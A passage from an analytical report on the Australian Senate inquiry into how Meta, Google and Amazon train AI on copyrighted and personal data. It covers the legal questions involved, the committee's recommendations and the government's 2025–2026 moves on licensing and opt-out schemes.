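The committee cited Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index against the companies. The index covers the resources that go into a model, the model itself and its use after release. The Australian Senate described Gemini's 47, Titan's 41 and the 49 for OpenAI's GPT-4 as among the lowest scores in the May 2024 edition. Developers disclosed least about data.

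When Sheldon raised these results at the hearing, Nicole Foster, Amazon's global director of AI policy, replied that the index was an academic standard, not an industry one. "Oh an independent view rather than an Amazon view," Sheldon said. His retort was fair, but the scores measure how much a company publishes, not how well it behaves. A developer can earn points for describing a model's uses while disclosing nothing about books.

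In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell from 58 to 40. Stanford's researchers had changed some of the indicators and added new companies, so the averages are not directly comparable. Amazon and Google ranked in the middle, and IBM scored 95. This suggests that a large company can disclose far more and stay in business, although IBM is not competing with Google to build the most capable models.

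The European Union has since tried to require more disclosure while leaving room for trade secrets. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template calls for narrative descriptions instead of technical detail and covers user data, among other sources, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The disclosure about user data is close to what Sheldon wanted to know. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. Google has published its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family.

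California has required developers since January 2026 to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. According to Mondaq, the summary must include the data's sources and owners and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law, arguing partly that it forces developers to reveal trade secrets. Commentators at the Institute for Law & AI thought that OpenAI's and Anthropic's decision to comply weakened this argument, according to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, an encyclopaedia article on the law.

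California's law does not define how much detail a "high-level summary" needs, and a company can write one that tells creators very little. Amazon's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* covers many of the items the law lists. In it, Amazon says its training data may include licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available material, some of it "rights-protected" and some of it personal. Amazon gives the size of its datasets as anything from thousands to trillions of data points. "Proprietary" material could include Kindle books and Audible recordings, but Amazon does not mention either service.

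## The accusation of theft, the laws Sheldon wanted and the government's response

The crime of theft generally means dishonestly taking someone's property and intending to keep it from them permanently. That doesn't describe a company copying a novel, because the novelist still has both her book and her copyright. Her legal complaint would be copyright infringement, which owners normally pursue in a civil court. "Piracy" is closer, since people have long used that word for large-scale unlicensed copying. Whether either word has a basis in law depends on whether the companies infringed copyright, which depends heavily on where they made their copies.

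### Copyright, and why the place of copying matters

Copyright gives an author or other owner the exclusive right to copy a work. It arises without registration and protects the way something is expressed, not the facts in it or its general style. AI developers copy works when they gather training data and again during training. Under Australian law, they need the owner's permission or a legal exception for this copying.

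Australia's "fair dealing" exceptions to copyright cover only fair uses for certain purposes, including research or study, criticism or review, and parody or satire. In a submission quoted in the final report, the Australian Copyright Council thought that scraping works for AI training was unlikely to qualify. It doubted that a court would consider it fair to copy people's work without payment to build something that competes with them.

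The American rule, "fair use", is not limited to a fixed list of purposes. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied and the effect on the market for it. A use that nobody had imagined when Congress wrote the law can therefore qualify. The final report blurs the difference between the American and Australian rules by calling Australia's exceptions "fair use" in one passage.

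The committee concluded that training on copyrighted works without permission was "likely to amount to a breach of copyright" in Australia. Later in the same chapter, it wrote that if the "widespread theft" of creative works was not already unlawful, "then it should be". These positions are compatible, because the committee could think the practice was probably illegal and still want Parliament to remove the doubt. But in the second passage it called the conduct theft while acknowledging that it might be lawful.

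Much of that doubt is about where the copying took place, because Australia's Copyright Act covers copying done in Australia. If Google copied a Melbourne author's novel onto servers in Virginia and trained a model there, the author would generally have to rely on American law, under which Google could argue fair use. The committee did not discuss where the copying took place when it called a breach likely. Location can decide a case. In 2025, the picture library Getty Images dropped its British claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

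American judges reached mixed conclusions in 2025. In February, a court in Delaware rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal cases to build a competing research tool that was not generative AI. In June, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to train on books and to scan printed books it had bought, but not to download millions of pirated books for a permanent library. Anthropic agreed in September to settle the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Southern Cross University describes the sum as "a very strong signal" to others. Alsup's ruling on scanned books may help to explain why Amazon was buying printed books in bulk in 2026.

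Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a case thirteen authors had brought over its training on pirated books. He said the authors had not produced enough evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their work, but that such training would be illegal in many circumstances. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

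None of these rulings binds an Australian court, but they distinguish how a company got a book from what it does with the book, and the word "pirates" blurs that distinction. Of the three companies, Meta fits the word most literally. The committee noted that Meta was facing American lawsuits over a database of more than 200,000 pirated books, up to 18,000 of them Australian. But in the published accounts of his November statement, Sheldon's specific complaint about Meta was about Facebook and Instagram, where the legal issue is mainly privacy.

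### The companies' case for using copyrighted works

Google was the most open of the three about its use of copyrighted works in general. Lucinda Longcroft, its director of government affairs for Australia and New Zealand, conceded at the August hearing that it trained on them without permission or payment. She pointed out that copyright generally lasts at least 70 years after an author's death. She said that if Google left out everything still in copyright, its models would lack data on modern events and on subjects such as LGBTQI rights, and would show bias or ignorance about them.

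Longcroft was right that old books alone would give a model too little information about modern life. But she compared using copyrighted works without permission only with leaving them out, and didn't consider paying for them. Her argument is strongest for the open web, where a developer could never trace and pay the author of every page. It is weak for novels and albums, because their publishers and collecting societies (bodies that license work and collect fees for many owners) are easy to find.

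OpenAI had gone further, saying it would be "impossible" to train leading models without copyrighted materials. That is also an argument more about access than price. Lemphers, a developer building what he calls Australia's answer to ChatGPT, told Southern Cross University that a company could train AI to a very high standard without infringing copyright. He wanted the government to set up a royalty system for the owners whose data went into the models.

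Meta told the committee in a written answer that the quantity of data made it "infeasible" to document and disclose individual items, and impossible to know for certain whether a particular public item was in copyright. This is partly true, because copyright needs no registration and a web page often doesn't identify its owner. But Meta could name the collections it used without settling who owned every item in them. Somebody had also counted the Australian titles in the database of pirated books, so the task is not hopeless for books.

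Amazon's Nicole Foster told senators that strict copyright could discourage companies from developing AI on Australian data. She said the availability of content would be "key in ensuring that non-dominant cultures are represented". Sheldon later asked in written questions whether Amazon's concern for Australian culture extended to paying the Australians who made it, but Amazon declined to answer.

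The committee called this argument "farcical" and attributed it to all three companies. It said the companies were investing billions because of AI's commercial potential, not out of philanthropy, and that if they wanted to support Australian creators, they should start by licensing their work. The point about motives is weaker than the committee's tone suggests, because a company can seek profit and still be right about representation. The point about licensing is much stronger, since a model would learn as much about Australia from a licensed song as from an unlicensed one.

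The Australian Society of Authors and the National Association for the Visual Arts told the committee that generative AI made it faster and easier to produce fake Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander art. A model needs examples of that art to imitate it, so being well represented in training data, which Foster described as a benefit, could harm Indigenous artists who had not agreed to it.

### The laws the committee recommended

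Recommendation 1 called for a dedicated AI law covering high-risk uses across the whole economy. The government had proposed such a law as one of three options in a September 2024 paper on mandatory "guardrails", or safety duties for developers and users of high-risk AI. Recommendation 3 would have put general-purpose models, including large language models, on a list of high-risk uses. A rule aimed at particular uses, such as screening job applicants, might miss a model with many uses. With general-purpose models on the list, the law would cover Meta, Google and Amazon whatever their customers did with the models.

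Three recommendations dealt with creative work. In Recommendation 8, the committee asked the government to keep consulting creators through the Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG), which the Attorney-General's Department had set up in December 2023. Recommendation 9 would require developers to disclose their use of copyrighted works in training, and to license and pay for them. If Parliament made these duties a condition of selling an AI product in Australia, they could apply to models trained overseas, which the Copyright Act largely does not cover. The committee did not say whether it intended this.

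Recommendation 10 asked for urgent consultation on paying creators for what AI systems produce. The idea appears in a joint submission from the Australian Writers' Guild and other screen bodies, which wanted developers to get permission first and then pay ongoing royalties. They argued that an AI can write a successful screenplay only because people had already written successful ones.

Copyright already applies if an output reproduces a "substantial part" of somebody's work, but it does not protect a writer's general style. A royalty on every commercial output would be much harder to put into practice than a fee for training, because nobody can normally say which screenplays contributed to a given scene, or by how much. It would therefore need a shared fund and a rule for dividing it. The committee said only that the matter warranted further investigation.

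Creators had told the committee they were worried about their incomes. In surveys cited in the report, 94 per cent of responding Writers' Guild members expected AI to damage their livelihoods, and 82 per cent of music creators feared it could stop them making a living from music. Creators' own representatives ran these surveys, which measured expectations rather than lost earnings. Overseas publishers welcomed the report's language. The International Publishers Association's *Australian Senate committee recommends action on AI* highlighted the phrase "unprecedented theft" and the call for licensing and payment.

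### The other senators

The two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, opposed only one recommendation outright, the one on AI that affects people's rights at work. They wrote in their *Dissenting report* that they did "not necessarily oppose" an AI law but wanted it only as a last resort, for gaps that changes to existing laws could not fill. They thought a list naming general-purpose models would be redundant if the law's principles were strong enough. They supported consultation on payment for outputs.

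The senators who disagreed with Labor about regulation shared its complaint that the companies were evasive, and were nearly as dissatisfied with them as Sheldon was. They described the companies' answers about private data as "very unclear" and called on all developers to be upfront about copyrighted works, but did not endorse a legal duty to disclose. On copyright they wrote of "potential violations", which is more accurate than "theft" because no court had ruled on the matter.

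In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024), Pocock supported every recommendation but wanted some to go "further, faster". He criticised multinational technology companies' "continued disdain" for governments and asked for a guardrails bill in the next sitting period. He also wanted an urgent bill to clarify how copyright applies to generative AI, along with money for enforcement and a copyright register. A register would not cover everything, but it would help companies like Meta find out who owned a work. The Greens made further recommendations on subjects including data centres, workers and copyright.

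### The exception the government ruled out

In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, reopened the question of whether to loosen copyright. According to MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI*, the commission's interim report set out three options: leaving the law alone, making licensing easier, or adding a fair dealing exception for text and data mining. The exception would let developers copy works for analysis or training without the owners' permission.

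Creators objected strongly, and on 26 October 2025 the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled the exception out. Bloomberg Law's *Australia Explores Copyright Law Changes to Meet AI Challenges* (2025) reported that the government would instead ask CAIRG, at a two-day meeting starting the next day, to consider paid collective licensing. Under such a scheme, a developer pays one body for access to many owners' works. Mallesons' *Creators first no text and data mining for Australia* notes that keeping licensing voluntary was also an option. The decision protected creators from a weaker law, but it did not require any company to disclose or pay for the works it had already used.

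In the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, the government chose to rely on existing laws and set up an AI Safety Institute instead of proposing the standalone law the committee wanted. The Australian Government (2026) confirmed that approach when it responded to the committee on 1 April 2026, sixteen months after the final report. It responded by theme and did not accept or reject each recommendation, which makes it easy to miss what it left out.

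| Recommendation | Response of 1 April 2026 | Later steps in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dedicated AI law | Existing laws to remain the foundation | Promise of AI standards in law; plans for an AI safety regulator |
| 3. General-purpose models classed as high-risk | No commitment to classify them this way | Plans for mandatory obligations on AI developers |
| 8. Consultation through CAIRG | Continued | Further consultation on licensing |
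| 9. Disclosure, licensing and payment | Licensing under consideration; no commitment on disclosure | Two licensing options, leaked in September |
| 10. Payment for AI outputs | No commitment | Leaked options concern training |

Recommendation 8 was the only one of the five that the government clearly carried out, and it was already doing so when the committee reported. In its response, the government allocated A$29.8 million over four years to the AI Safety Institute, which will test advanced models and advise ministers but "will not be a regulator". On copyright, officials had consulted CAIRG about licensing, the status of AI-generated material and a possible small claims forum. A cheaper forum would help an illustrator who knew that a company had copied her work, but it would not help her find out whether one had.

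### From "theft" to an opt-out

The government's position shifted again within months. On 2 July 2026, AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026) reported on an open letter with more than 7,000 signatures. The music rights body APRA AMCOS led the campaign after reports that companies had trained AI on Australian songs without consent. AI companies were also lobbying, and Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026) reported that one politician called Anthropic's proposal a "dirty deal". *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Labor as split over whether to grant a copyright exemption in exchange for data centres.

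Prime Minister Anthony Albanese seemed to settle the matter on 15 July, when he said that no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI without the artist's control, including control of the price (Copyright Agency, 2026). "Anything less, is theft," he said. Like Sheldon, Albanese spoke of theft, but he was stating a principle and not accusing named companies.

The prime minister also announced an Office of AI in his own department and a set of Australian standards for AI. CommBank's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* treated the standards as a commitment to legislate. *'Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation'* (Jenke, 2026) reported that Annabelle Herd, head of the recording industry body ARIA, told AI companies it was time "to get on with licensing". A UTS commentary published the next day was more cautious, calling the speech "long on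 rhetoric and short on detail" (UTS, 2026).

Some of the detail emerged on 15 September, when Pocock tabled leaked consultation documents titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options, both of them opt-out systems. Under the first, an AI company that had signed deals with enough rights companies could train on any other Australian material whose owners had not "digitally protected" it. Under the second, AI companies would sign deals with collecting societies, whose licences would also cover people in the same industry who had never joined the societies.

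Pocock said the plan "flips the protection on copyright". Michaelia Cash, the Coalition's legal affairs spokeswoman, called it a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". She was right about consent, since a songwriter who did nothing would lose the power to refuse. But her description leaves out payment. Both options required AI companies to make deals with at least some owners, though under the first, a writer outside those deals might receive nothing for work that the company could now use legally. Either option is hard to reconcile with Albanese's promise that artists would control the price. The government said it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation.

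OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly said that week that the company wasn't ready to discuss training models in Australia while the "copyright barriers" remained. Dean Ormston, chief executive of APRA AMCOS, replied that investment conditional on rewriting a country's intellectual property law "is not investment". Information Age also reported that Anthropic was expected to use a planned Queensland data centre to run its Claude models, but not to train them unless the law changed. Strict copyright law can keep AI training out of Australia, but it doesn't stop companies from using Australian books to train models elsewhere.

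Foreign rightsholders joined the opposition in October. In a letter to Albanese, the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other groups objected to reported plans for a "safe harbor", or legal protection, for AI developers that paid into a fund or reached a set number of deals. They warned that it would destroy the growing market for voluntary licences. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) wrote on 2 November that the government had still released no legislative text. The coalition understood that ministers were also considering a statutory licence, under which the law itself would grant permission in return for payment.

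The government moved closer to the committee on AI safety. Dundas Lawyers reported that on 10 November the government set out plans for an AI safety regulator and mandatory obligations for AI developers, which both go beyond its April response. If Parliament passes these measures, they would meet part of what recommendations 1 and 3 sought, but safety duties alone would not require developers to pay authors.

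The copyright plans still faced opposition later that month. Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) reported that a former head of the competition regulator preferred licensing negotiations or court intervention, and warned of a constitutional challenge. Australia's constitution requires federal laws that acquire property to provide "just terms", which could become an issue if the government let companies use work without its owner's agreement. APRA launched a public campaign, "Not theirs to take", according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026). If the government brings a copyright bill to the Senate, Sheldon's job as its chief whip there will include getting Labor senators to vote for it.
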